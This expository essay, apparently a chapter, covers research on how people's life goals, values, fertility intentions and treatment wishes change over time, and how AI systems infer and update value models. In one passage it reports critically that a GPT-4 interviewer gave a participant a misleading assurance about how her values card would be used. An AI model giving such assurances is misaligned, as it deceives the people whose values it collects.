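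Most studies cover only one or two of these questions. They usually measure life goals, such as having children or being rich, and few measure values. A person can stop pursuing a goal once she reaches it, but a value can continue to guide her.

### Life goals from 18 to 40

Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife*, followed students who entered the University of California, Berkeley in 1992. The students rated about two dozen life goals from 1 (not important to me) to 5 (very important to me), six times during college and once more at about 40. Of the 508 who began, 251 took part in the last round. The table shows the correlations between earlier and later ratings, corrected for measurement error, and the change in the average rating, in standard deviations.

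| Type of goal | Example | Correlation, 18 to 40 | Correlation, 22 to 40 | Change in average, 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Devoting attention to my spiritual life | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| Family | Having children | 0.58 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| Aesthetic | Writing good fiction | 0.57 | 0.62 | −0.38 |
| Political | Becoming a community leader | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Social | Helping others in need | 0.44 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
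| Hedonistic | Having fun | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Economic | Having a high-status career | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.16 |

A correlation of 0.36 doesn't help much in predicting what one person will want. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of the students in the top half for economic goals at 18 would still be in the top half at 40, compared with 50% by chance. For family goals the figure is about 70%. An 18-year-old's wish for a family is therefore a fairly good guide to how her goals will compare with her classmates' in midlife, unlike her wish for a prestigious career, which predicts this only weakly.

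Answers at 22 predicted later goals better than answers at the start of college did, especially for careers. Students' rankings relative to one another changed almost as much during four years of college (an average correlation of 0.63) as in the following 18 years (0.55). The lawyer's hope at 30 may be even more stable, but the researchers collected no ratings between the end of college and age 40.

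The average importance of every type of goal fell. Atherton and colleagues estimate that 97% of people came to care less about family goals and 90% came to care less about economic ones, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Given an average fall of 0.13 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.58 between ratings at 18 and 40, one would expect only about 56% of people to rate family goals lower at 40. The higher figures come from a model that fits a trend to each person. Such models can pull individual trends towards the group's, so the decline was probably much less uniform than those figures suggest.

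A goal's rating can also fall because the person has achieved it. A woman of 40 with two daughters may give "having children" a 2 because she has finished having them, though she values being a parent more than ever. Atherton and colleagues suggest that some people had reached their goals by 40, and that others had decided that a goal was out of reach or conflicted with something more important. The ratings do not show which of these reasons applies. The participants were also graduates of a leading university, and their median salary was $97,000, so they probably had a better chance than most people of getting what they wanted.

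### The values people imagine having

Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, gave 934 people in four British studies a version of the Schwartz Value Survey. Participants rated their past and present values and the values they expected to hold in the future, except for half of one small student sample, who rated only their present values as a comparison group.

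The students expected nearly every kind of value to matter more to them later, including helping others, success and wealth, and adventure. They expected only the conservation values, such as obedience and respect for tradition, to stay roughly level. When people's values actually change, values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle tend to move in opposite directions, so someone who comes to care more about wealth and influence usually comes to care less about equality. The students showed no sign of expecting this, even when the questionnaire listed only values from two opposing groups.

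In the fourth study, of 520 members of the public, people under 35 also expected power and success to matter more to them, while those over 35 expected them to matter less. The older participants also expected their concern for others to grow, which fits the circle better. Foad and colleagues wonder whether experience had taught the older participants that they could not have everything, or whether their circumstances had changed.

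Nobody followed these people to see what they came to value, but other evidence suggests that the young ones were too optimistic. The Berkeley students rated every type of goal lower at 40 than at 18, and neither the Dutch nor the German panel showed people growing more ambitious on average. The comparison is loose, because a goal can lose importance once someone reaches it. Still, expecting to care more about almost everything resembles the tendency to overlook decline that Molouki and colleagues found.

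Imagined future values predicted what people said they would do. The 520 adults rated how likely they were to do 16 things in the future, such as trying unfamiliar foods or giving time or money to charity. Foad and colleagues compared how well present and imagined future values predicted these intentions, scoring each value by its importance relative to the others. A coefficient of 0 means that a value added nothing to the prediction.

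| Values and the intentions that express them | Present values | Imagined future values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Conservation | 0.17 | 0.21 |

For openness and self-enhancement, people's expected future values predicted their intentions better than their present values did. With unadjusted scores, however, conservation intentions followed present values (0.52) and not future ones. Participants also reported their values and intentions in one sitting. A man who pictures himself as adventurous at 60 will naturally say that he expects to try new foods, and both answers may be wrong. The result shows that people's pictures of the future are consistent, but testing their accuracy would require a study that returns to the same people years later.

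Describing who they would like to become may also change what people say about their present values. In one of the student samples, those who rated past, present and future together gave openness values an average present importance of 5.02 on a scale from −1 to 7, compared with 4.03 in the comparison group. The lawyer, at 30, might likewise describe herself as more open to change if she had just been asked who she would like to be at 40.

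### Intentions to have children

Births are a good test of whether people achieve what they hope for, because the outcome is clear and demographers have asked about it for decades. They usually ask about intentions, which are firmer than hopes. Beaujouan (2021), in *Late fertility intentions increase over time in Austria*, counted an intention as strong only if people wanted a child now or were certain they intended to have one within three years. She then checked who had a child over about four years, and reports figures from a similar Australian study.

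| People with a strong intention | Men who had a child | Women who had a child |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, aged 35 to 37 | 67% | 48% |
| Australia, aged 38 and over | 52% | 24% |
| Austria, aged 39 to 41 | About 20% | Under 10% |

Even with a firm intention, Australian women in their mid-thirties fulfilled it no more than about half the time, and Austrian women of about 40 usually did not. The Austrian figures are rough because only 186 women and 176 men aged 30 to 41 had strong intentions.

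People changing their minds explains only part of this. More than a third of the Austrians over 30 with a strong intention to have a child had not had one four years later but still held that intention. The gap between men and women also suggests that some people lacked the opportunity, because age limits a woman's fertility more than a man's, and men often have younger partners.

Biology cannot be the whole explanation either. According to Beaujouan, 35% to 45% of women who start trying to conceive at 40 will never have a child, so more than half will. Far fewer than half of the Austrian women did. Some probably had no partner, or had one who did not want a child. Others may already have been trying for years, in which case the women still hoping for a child at 40 included many who had found it hard to conceive.

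People can also stop wanting something after losing the chance to have it. Beaujouan cites American research on women born around 1960 who were childless at 40. About 22% of them still wanted a child. By 46, only 3% of the whole group had had one, and 8% still wanted one. On these figures, at least half of the women who had wanted a child at 40 had stopped wanting one without having had one. A researcher who first interviewed these women at 46 would record that they did not want children, without knowing that they had wanted them six years earlier.

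As with forecasts of feelings, an average can look accurate because individual errors cancel out. *Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size* describes this pattern in the United States, where people have about as many children on average as they intend, but many individuals have more or fewer. *Didn’t Plan One but got One* uses European panels to study people who became parents without intending to, or sooner than they had intended.

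*Trends and Levels in Men's and Women's Fertility Goals* finds that the share of Americans who intended to have a child, or another child, fell between 2011 and 2019. The surveys questioned different people each time, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. *Multiple dimensions of uncertainty in fertility goals* distinguishes how sure people are that they will carry out an intention from how intensely they hold it. The lawyer could long for a child but doubt that she will have one, and a single question about whether she intends to have one would not measure both.

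### Wanting money at 18

A survey of students who entered selective American colleges in 1976 links an early financial goal to both achievement and satisfaction. At 17 or 18, the students rated the importance of being very well off financially from 1 (not important) to 4 (essential). About 12,000 of them answered further questions between 1995 and 1997, in their late thirties. According to the World Database of Happiness, 45% of those approached did not respond.

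Those who had wanted money tended to have more of it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked on the study, describes the results in a passage of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that Econlib (2012) reproduces. Among 597 doctors and other medical professionals, each extra point on the four-point scale went with over $14,000 more in annual income. Among married women without jobs, each point went with over $12,000 more in household income. Wanting money may have shaped their choices, for instance by leading a medical student to choose surgery over general practice. But some 18-year-olds may have rated money as essential because they already had good reason to think they could earn it.

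Nickerson, Schwarz and colleagues (2003), in *Zeroing in on the dark side of the American Dream*, found that among these people, those who had cared more about money at 18 were slightly less satisfied with their lives. The coefficient in the database is −0.04 per point, so people who rated money "essential" would score about 0.12 lower on a five-point scale than those who rated it "not important". An effect this small is statistically significant because there were thousands of respondents.

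The effect of wanting to be well off on later satisfaction depended on income. Among people who had called being well off essential, those with household incomes above $200,000 were 0.57 points more satisfied than those below $50,000. Among people who had called it unimportant, the gap was 0.12 points. But people who had wanted money more were less satisfied with their family life at every level of income.

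These results suggest that many of the students still cared about money 20 years later, because failing to become rich should not have troubled them much if they had stopped wanting to be. Kahneman draws a similar conclusion in remarks published by Big Think, saying that people who had said at 18 that money did not matter much to them still did not care much about it in middle age. This evidence is indirect, because what people valued is inferred from how closely their satisfaction followed their income.

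The same reasoning applies to the students in the survey who had wanted to become accomplished in a performing art. They were the least satisfied 20 years later, which Kahneman attributes to the goal being especially hard to attain. If he is right, the would-be actors still wanted to act and lacked the opportunity. But acting may also attract people who are less easily satisfied, and some who succeeded may have been poor.

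Satisfaction also seems to follow fulfilled hopes over a lifetime. In *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, Plagnol and Easterlin (2008) report that early in adulthood, American women are more likely than men to have the family life and possessions they want, and are happier. They find that later in life, men are more likely to have these things and are happier than women.

### Attaining different kinds of aspiration

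In the survey of 1976 entrants, people who had wanted to be rich were much more satisfied if they had become rich. *The path taken* (Niemiec, Ryan and Deci, 2008), a well-known study of 147 Americans surveyed one year and two years after college, reached a gloomier conclusion about money. The graduates rated how important seven aspirations were to them and how far they had attained each. The researchers call four intrinsic (personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health) and three extrinsic (money, fame and an appealing image).

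People who placed more importance on intrinsic aspirations reported having attained more of them a year later, and the same was true of extrinsic aspirations. The coefficients were 0.51 and 0.67 respectively, where 0 would mean no relation. However, this analysis left out how much people had attained at the start, and attainment hardly changed during the year. A graduate may have valued friendship because she already had close friends, and she would still have had them a year later without working towards anything.

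Some aspirations were also so common that they did little to distinguish one person from another. Close relationships had an average importance of 6.77 on a seven-point scale, and the correlation between rating them as important and attaining them was only 0.29. Knowing that the lawyer shares such a common hope therefore does little to help predict whether she will attain it.

The next table shows how attainment related to well-being (life satisfaction, self-esteem and positive feelings) and to ill-being (anxiety, negative feelings and physical symptoms) in the second year. Each coefficient is adjusted for the other kind of attainment.

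| Aspirations attained | Well-being | Ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.77 | −0.66 |
| Extrinsic | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The University of Rochester (2009) overstated the findings of Niemiec and colleagues when it announced that progress towards money, good looks and admiration "can actually make a person less happy". Before the adjustment for intrinsic attainment, none of the three extrinsic attainments correlated significantly with anxiety, negative feelings or symptoms, and people who had attained more fame or a better image reported somewhat more well-being. In the analysis of changes over the year, the link between extrinsic attainment and ill-being fell just short of statistical significance.

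Hardly any of the graduates had become rich. Their average attainment of money was 2.30 out of 7, so the study mostly compares people who had little money with people who had slightly more. It also does not report whether money made more difference to those who had wanted it most, which is what mattered among the 1976 entrants.

The benefit of attaining intrinsic goals is better supported, since it also appeared in the changes over the year. Part of it may still come from overlap between the questions, because someone in a good mood is likely to say both that she has grown as a person and that she thinks well of herself.

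Niemiec and colleagues explain the benefit through the psychological needs for autonomy, competence and close ties to others. Their figures for these needs look wrong. People's first-year scores had almost no correlation with their second-year scores on the same scales (between −0.02 and 0.02), although nearly everything else in the study was stable. The first-year scores were also nearly unrelated to how people felt at the time. Matching the first year's answers to the wrong participants would produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, the data cannot show that a change in these needs explains the benefit. *The path from intrinsic aspirations to subjective well-being* (Hope, Holding and colleagues, 2018) later reported a similar explanation from a larger study.

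The two studies measured feelings and general satisfaction, which also depend on health, marriage and recent news. Neither measured whether people were glad to have attained a particular goal.

### Instructions for a future illness

A stated preference needs to be more reliable in a living will than in any of these goals. In a living will, a person says which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide. She usually writes it while healthy, about a condition she has never had, and doctors may act on it when she can no longer say whether she still agrees. If she refuses a treatment and dies, nobody can ask her afterward whether she is satisfied with that choice.

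A person's instructions about future medical treatment may depend on a mistaken forecast, since healthy people expect to feel much worse on dialysis than patients actually feel. A retired teacher might write at 60 that she would refuse dialysis because she could not bear to lose her independence, then accept it at 68 when her kidneys are failing. She may have come to care less about independence. Or she may care about it as much as ever but have found that she can still live alone and see her friends between sessions, in which case only her belief about dialysis has changed.

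The instruction "no dialysis" looks equally unreliable either way. If she had also written down her reason, her family could have asked whether it still applied. If she really had stopped caring about independence and could no longer explain herself, they would still face the harder question of whether to follow her earlier instruction or her present wishes.

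## How AI systems build a value model from hopes and life stories

People can answer a language model's questions about the reasons for their wishes, such as the retired teacher's refusal of dialysis, by telling stories. The language model extracts a value from each story to build a value model, and the person checks the value. An assistant then uses it in a decision.

Suppose a chatbot asks the lawyer when she last lived the way she hopes to. She describes a Saturday when she left her phone at home and spent an hour looking for snails with her friend's son. The chatbot writes that she values giving children her full attention, and she agrees. Six months later, the assistant that manages her calendar turns down a Saturday conference.

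Each step could have gone wrong. The question invited her to pick a good day, and she may have picked one that flatters her. She might have enjoyed the hour with the snails more out of relief at being away from work than out of any interest in children. She may have agreed with the description because she would like it to be true. Even if the description is true, the assistant still had to decide whether this value should outweigh a conference that might have helped her career, and she hadn't said anything that settled that.

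Lee and Law (2023), in *Value Reflection*, doubt that a general question such as "what values are important to you?" means much without context. They cite a study in which people struggled to clearly connect their values with their experiences. Asking about a particular Saturday avoids some of this difficulty, but the model then has to make the connection.

The same word can also stand for different values. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people to watch a simulated agent pick apples on a grid of four orchards, one of which it owned, and say whether it behaved respectfully. Between them, participants used 12 different criteria, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only two people used the same set. A language model guessed each person's criteria, suggested others to consider and asked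 for a response.

Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios as respectful or not. A model that used the whole dialogue reproduced people's labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a model that used only their first explanations. Guessing would score 50%. Asking for reasons apparently helped, but people labelled the scenarios after reading the suggestions, so some of the gain may have come from people adopting the suggested criteria. The study tested both models on judgements that people made within the same session.

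### One interview and its values card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used GPT-4 to interview people about their choices. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, if she considers that attention part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second concern reflects what she cherishes. The chatbot lists such concerns on a "values card" with a title and a short summary.

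These values are narrower than Schwartz's. Two people who both value honesty might have different cards, because one focuses on the limits of her evidence and the other on how a listener could misunderstand her.

The researchers recruited 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three contentious questions and said what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. In one published interview, the question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The participant replied that the girl should not have one, because life is sacred and abortion is murder.

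The chatbot asked her for a time she had made a decision on this basis. She quoted the commandment against killing. It asked again, and she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

When the chatbot asked what she noticed looking back, she said that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She said she now thought about how other people would feel, whereas at the time she had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. She added that reading the Bible kept her on the right path. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

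It then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The card listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where they guide decisions.

This card leaves out most of her story. She had described a change in her values, from thinking mainly of herself to considering others, and the card mentions neither the change nor the other people. She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing. The system's handling of duplicates might explain this. When a new card closely matches one from an earlier interview, the system shows the earlier card instead, so a participant may be checking a description based on someone else's interview. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

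She answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. When it asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value without showing her a revised card.

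The assurance was misleading, because the study was collecting cards for a shared guide to how a model should behave. The transcript is also a reason to be cautious about the finding that 97% of participants arrived at a card, since a person can finish the interview with her main objection unresolved.

The method has another difficulty with hopes. Klingefjord and colleagues think that people will struggle to claim values they have never lived by, because only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what to pay attention to when doing so. This makes it harder to manipulate the process with slogans, but it also puts an aspirant at a disadvantage. The lawyer may have few stories about being patient. If a participant has no story, the chatbot can ask about someone she admires and what that person would notice. The lawyer could describe a teacher she admires, but the card would then record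 patience as she sees it from outside. An assistant that didn't distinguish this from patience she had practised herself might treat her as already patient.

### Which value is wiser

Cards can conflict, and a collection of them does not settle which one a model should follow. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore asked participants whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. They define value B as wiser than value A in a given context if a person who learns to choose by B no longer needs A in that context. B might clarify what was important about A, or balance A with something else that matters.

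One of the three questions came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework and spent all his time at his computer. Some participants' cards favoured instilling discipline, while others favoured sparking curiosity. GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who had valued discipline as a way to achievement and personal growth, then realised that curiosity could do more to produce both. Participants agreed that this person had become wiser. They did not rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment, because switching between those two would mean caring about a different good.

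When most participants who judge a story say yes, the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second. These arrows form a "moral graph". PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, then scores the cards by the arrows that lead to them. If one arrow runs from discipline to curiosity and another from curiosity to a third card, the first arrow also adds to the third card's score, even if nobody compared that card with discipline.

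The study produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. When participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common card from those interviews was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, this card rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the process can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand, though the result covers only one card on one question.

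The stories GPT-4 wrote are the weakest part of the procedure. The researchers had the model write each one so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that its biases could affect the results. A participant who said yes may have been responding to how persuasive the story was. Researchers could test this by showing other people an equally persuasive story about a parent who gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline.

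Even a reliable arrow records only what people think of a change in someone else. It does not predict that a particular father who values discipline will come to prefer curiosity, or justify an assistant treating him as if he already does. In the graph's religious branch, the top card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. The woman in the interview might well have refused to call that value wiser, given what she said about other religions.

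### Values inferred from casual conversation

People may present themselves differently when they know someone is asking about their values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried to avoid this by having 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with a bot named Day. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages, on subjects from gaming to burnout. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire covering Schwartz's 19 narrower values, and a language model used their chats to answer the same questions for them.

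On a six-point scale, the model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. This is better than chance, since random answers would match 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, depending on the participant's answer. But the 63.6% is not strong evidence of insight into individuals, because a model that always answered 4 would be within one point of everyone who answered 3, 4 or 5.

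| Value | Same answer | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% |
| Caring for people one is close to | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Protecting one's public image | 19.0% | 50.8% |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% |

The model did best on the two values that matter most to the lawyer's hope, though Yun and colleagues suggest that achievement may have been easy to recognise in a young and ambitious group. The model tended to underrate tradition and sometimes relied on weak evidence. For example, it rated one man low on valuing wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

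Participants filled in the questionnaire under instructions to answer as they were, not as they would like to be. Their hopes came up in another task, in which each participant wrote three questions for vetting a potential friend. Four participants included some version of "What do you want to do with your life?" Language models then answered in each participant's place, and the participant rated how much each answer was "like me", from 1 to 6, without knowing what it was based on.

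| Basis of the model's answer | Average rating on personal questions |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
| Randomly chosen values | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.27 |

Answers based on random values scored above the midpoint of 3.5, and some participants said they rated these answers fairly well because the answers were nice or general. Answers based on the chats scored a little over one point higher. The ratings also reflect both content and style, and participants often commented on style. Yun and colleagues averaged the ratings for questions about life plans with those for questions about having fun, so the figures do not show how well the model predicted aspirations in particular.

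The evidence of over-trust comes from interviews in which participants read the model's explanations. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he never talked about it. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." His silence had been taken as a sign of indifference, and the explanation led him to doubt his own answer. A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 accepted the model's 2 as fair because she was doing little to help. But a person can value nature and still do little about it.

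Two other participants changed their minds for a better reason: they realised from the explanations that they had misread questions. All four cases would look much the same to an observer, because each person read a fluent explanation and then revised an answer. Asking the questions again a month later, without the explanations, would help to distinguish corrections from mere persuasion.

In a blind comparison of two charts, 15 of the 20 participants thought their questionnaire answers represented their values better than the model's answers did. By the end of the study, 13 agreed that AI can understand human values. The study measured success by whether the model agreed with a person's questionnaire answers or with her view of herself during an interview, so it tested only how well the model matched what she thought at the time. The explanations may also have persuaded some of the 13 to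 agree.

### Wishes about medical treatment

People who write instructions for a future illness often need help working out what they want. For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) observed consultations at a Taiwanese hospital, where doctors, nurses and social workers help people plan their care. A social worker described someone who said nothing during the consultation and chose to receive every treatment. The shocked family kept asking questions afterwards and learned that the person wanted to die with dignity, which meant signing a new form.

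Planning websites can miss such mistakes because they do not use what people write about their values. A user of one test site wrote that quality of life mattered more to him than length of life. He noticed that if he then chose aggressive resuscitation, the site would not point out the contradiction.

PreCare adds three AI assistants to a planning website. One interviews the user about her values and asks follow-up questions when an answer is vague. Another answers medical questions using a database that doctors have checked, and the third goes through the consequences of each option, such as the cost and the burden on carers. Twelve people tried the site with and without the assistants. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 preferred having them. Participants also felt the assistants helped them explore their values and made them more confident in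 their decisions.

One participant refused all treatments after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. The participant said they would probably have accepted everything without the assistants. As with the teacher's dialysis, a new belief may have changed the decision without any change in values.

Another participant became less confident because the assistants revealed gaps in their understanding. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the AI should show more empathy to reduce such frustration. But this lower confidence may have been more accurate, so greater confidence is a doubtful sign of success. The study also measured confidence in the same session as the decision, and did not test whether people would stand by their choices once they were ill.

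PreCare leaves the decision to the person, but bioethicists also debate whether a language model should use an incapacitated patient's records and writings to predict what she would want. According to research that Hsu and colleagues cite, 42.5% of people require a decision about life-sustaining treatment in their final days, and 70.3% of those people, or about 30% of everyone, cannot make it themselves. Relatives usually decide for them, but even spouses disagreed with patients in up to 46.6% of cases.

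A model might well do better than that, but it is hard to say what would count as a correct prediction. If researchers compared its answers with what healthy people say they would want, a model that perfectly reproduced the retired teacher's answers at 60 would be marked correct, even though it would wrongly predict that she would refuse dialysis at 68. Testing it on patients who can still say what they want would be better, though they may differ from those who cannot.

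A model's accuracy would not settle who should decide, either. A patient may want her daughter to choose, even if she knows that a model would predict her wishes correctly more often, because she trusts her daughter or wants her to have a say. The patient could state in advance whether a prediction should count and whether her daughter may overrule it.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

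Recommendation systems usually learn from clicks, so they share the weakness of an assistant that learns only from the lawyer's calendar. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that stated preferences are not enough on their own, since people often cannot explain what they prefer. It suggests combining what people say with what they do and signs of their psychological state, such as search queries.

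In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 6,488 people, tailoring recommendations either to people's actual preferences or to the preferences they would ideally have. Recommendations tailored to ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to think their time was well spent, and were willing to pay more.

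A company that counted only clicks would have chosen the system that left people less satisfied, which supports giving people's ideals some weight alongside their behaviour. Success here meant that people endorsed the recommendations soon after the experience. This is a stronger test than reproducing an answer, but it provides little evidence of how people would judge the recommendations a year later. A man may feel pleased with himself for spending an evening watching documentaries and still give them up within a month. The lawyer's hope also concerns ten years of her life, and she could lose a partnership by following it, whereas a poor recommendation does very little harm.

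### Agents built from life interviews

A long interview about someone's life gives a model far more information than a single story. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used such interviews to build agents that answer questions as particular people would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents using interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire, 86% as consistently as the people did when asked again.

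The 86% is the agents' accuracy divided by people's consistency in repeating their own answers two weeks later, so the agents' unadjusted accuracy was lower. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a later set of agents, called "digital twins", representing 2,058 Americans. Their accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 after this adjustment, which implies that the people's own consistency was about 0.82 (0.72 / 0.88).

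A twin can score well by describing a typical person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested personality predictions, found that many models' predictions stayed close to typical scores, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only in some cases. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their twins had almost identical averages on one scale (3.579 and 3.573), but the twins' scores varied less than the people's. A twin of the lawyer might therefore answer like an average ambitious 30-year-old and miss her unusual wish to care less about work.

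Most of these tests concern the present. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) comes closer to testing a forecast. It builds personas from the pre-2023 answers of members of the LISS survey panel, then compares the personas' predictions with the same people's later answers.

A model that cannot foresee change can score well even on this test. Suppose 80 of 100 people give the same answer as before and 20 change theirs. A persona that copies the old answers will be right 80% of the time and wrong about everyone who changed. Researchers would have to score a model separately on those 20 people to find out whether it could help the lawyer.

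All these agents are judged by how well they reproduce people's answers. Suppose the lawyer's twin correctly predicts that at 40 she will rate her career as very important. She could give that rating whether she is happy about it or regrets never becoming the person she had hoped to be. To find out which, someone would have to ask her at 40 what she thought of the choices an assistant had made for her by then.

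## Revising the value model as the person changes

If an assistant works for the lawyer for ten years, her answers will change. Suppose she rates the importance of family life 6 in March and 8 in May. She may have come to care more about it, or she may have answered in March after a bad afternoon with her friend's son. If the assistant revises its value model after every answer, it will follow her moods, but if it never does, it may still be turning down Saturday conferences years after she has started wanting to go.

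### Kidney decisions over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's moral choices vary over a few days. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life the transplant would add and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

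The sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 did so in all five. When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their usual choice in about 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts conflicted. People who took more facts into account were also less consistent.

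The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time). They then grouped people by how steady their repeated answers and estimated weights were.

| Repeated answers | Estimated weights | People | Change over the sessions |
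|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Did the same, but used more facts at the start |
| Varying | Steady | 55 | Kept using many facts in much the same way |
| Varying | Shifting | 153 | Kept using many facts, but changed their importance a lot |

Instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher when that person's answers and weights both varied than when both were steady. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, though it made more errors than the single-person networks in every group.

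Even a perfect model of the person would leave part of that gap. If someone picks at random, choosing patient A 80% of the time and patient B 20%, the best prediction is always A, which will be wrong 20% of the time. Random answers also make the estimated weights unstable, because 60 choices are few for estimating eight weights. This may be why people whose answers varied usually had shifting weights too.

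The growth in errors is better evidence of real change. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the people who varied most, its error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four such tests. Constant noise would have produced a constant error rate. But people who grew tired and careless would also have become harder to predict, so the rise does not show that anyone had changed their mind.

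Fatigue may also explain why some people came to rely on one fact. They may have discovered what mattered most to them, or just wanted to finish the remaining kidney decisions quickly. An AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone are not enough to distinguish them. The people who kept using many facts are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a settled view yet, or they may think that such a decision deserves a complicated answer.

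The study's stability score combines noise with change, but the researchers could have partly separated them. Each session took about 22 minutes and included every repeated pair twice, so they could have compared reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. If people reversed themselves as often within 22 minutes as over a week, most of the variation would be noise.

Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. A participant who says she now favours parents because she has been thinking about their children has probably learned something, unlike one who says he changed his answer because he wanted to finish. But reasons can also mislead. The people with the steadiest answers tended to rate more facts as important than their choices reflected, although this difference between the groups was only marginally significant and did not appear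 on two similar measures.

The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and two weeks is too short to show much about values. But if people reverse up to a fifth of their answers to a difficult question within days, an assistant should change its model very little when the lawyer answers differently once.

### A hope as evidence

An assistant can treat a hope like any other imperfect measurement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people like the lawyer later rate the importance of family life at 5 out of 10 on average, with a variance of 1, so about two-thirds fall between 4 and 6. The lawyer hopes to rate it 9, but such hopes are 1 point too high on average, so the assistant first lowers hers to 8.

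It then has to decide how far to move from 5 towards 8. That depends on how widely people's later ratings scatter around their corrected hopes. If the variance of this error is s, and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

5 + (8 − 5) × 1 / (1 + s).

If s is 3, the hope gets a weight of 0.25 and the estimate is 5.75. If s is 1, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 6.5.

The weight equals the square of the correlation between hopes and later ratings. As a rough guide to realistic values, comparing the Berkeley students' family goals at 18 with those at 40 would give a weight of about 0.34 and an estimate of 6.0. Using their goals at 22 instead would give a weight of about 0.46 and an estimate of 6.4. These figures are only a stand-in, because the students rated the goals they had at the time rather than the goals they hoped to have.

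This calculation treats the lawyer's hope only as evidence of what will happen, but she may also be asking for help in becoming the person she hopes to be. When a patient tells her doctor that she hopes to stop smoking, he may know that most attempts fail. The low odds are a reason to offer her more help, and he would be a poor doctor if he dropped the subject because she would probably go on smoking.

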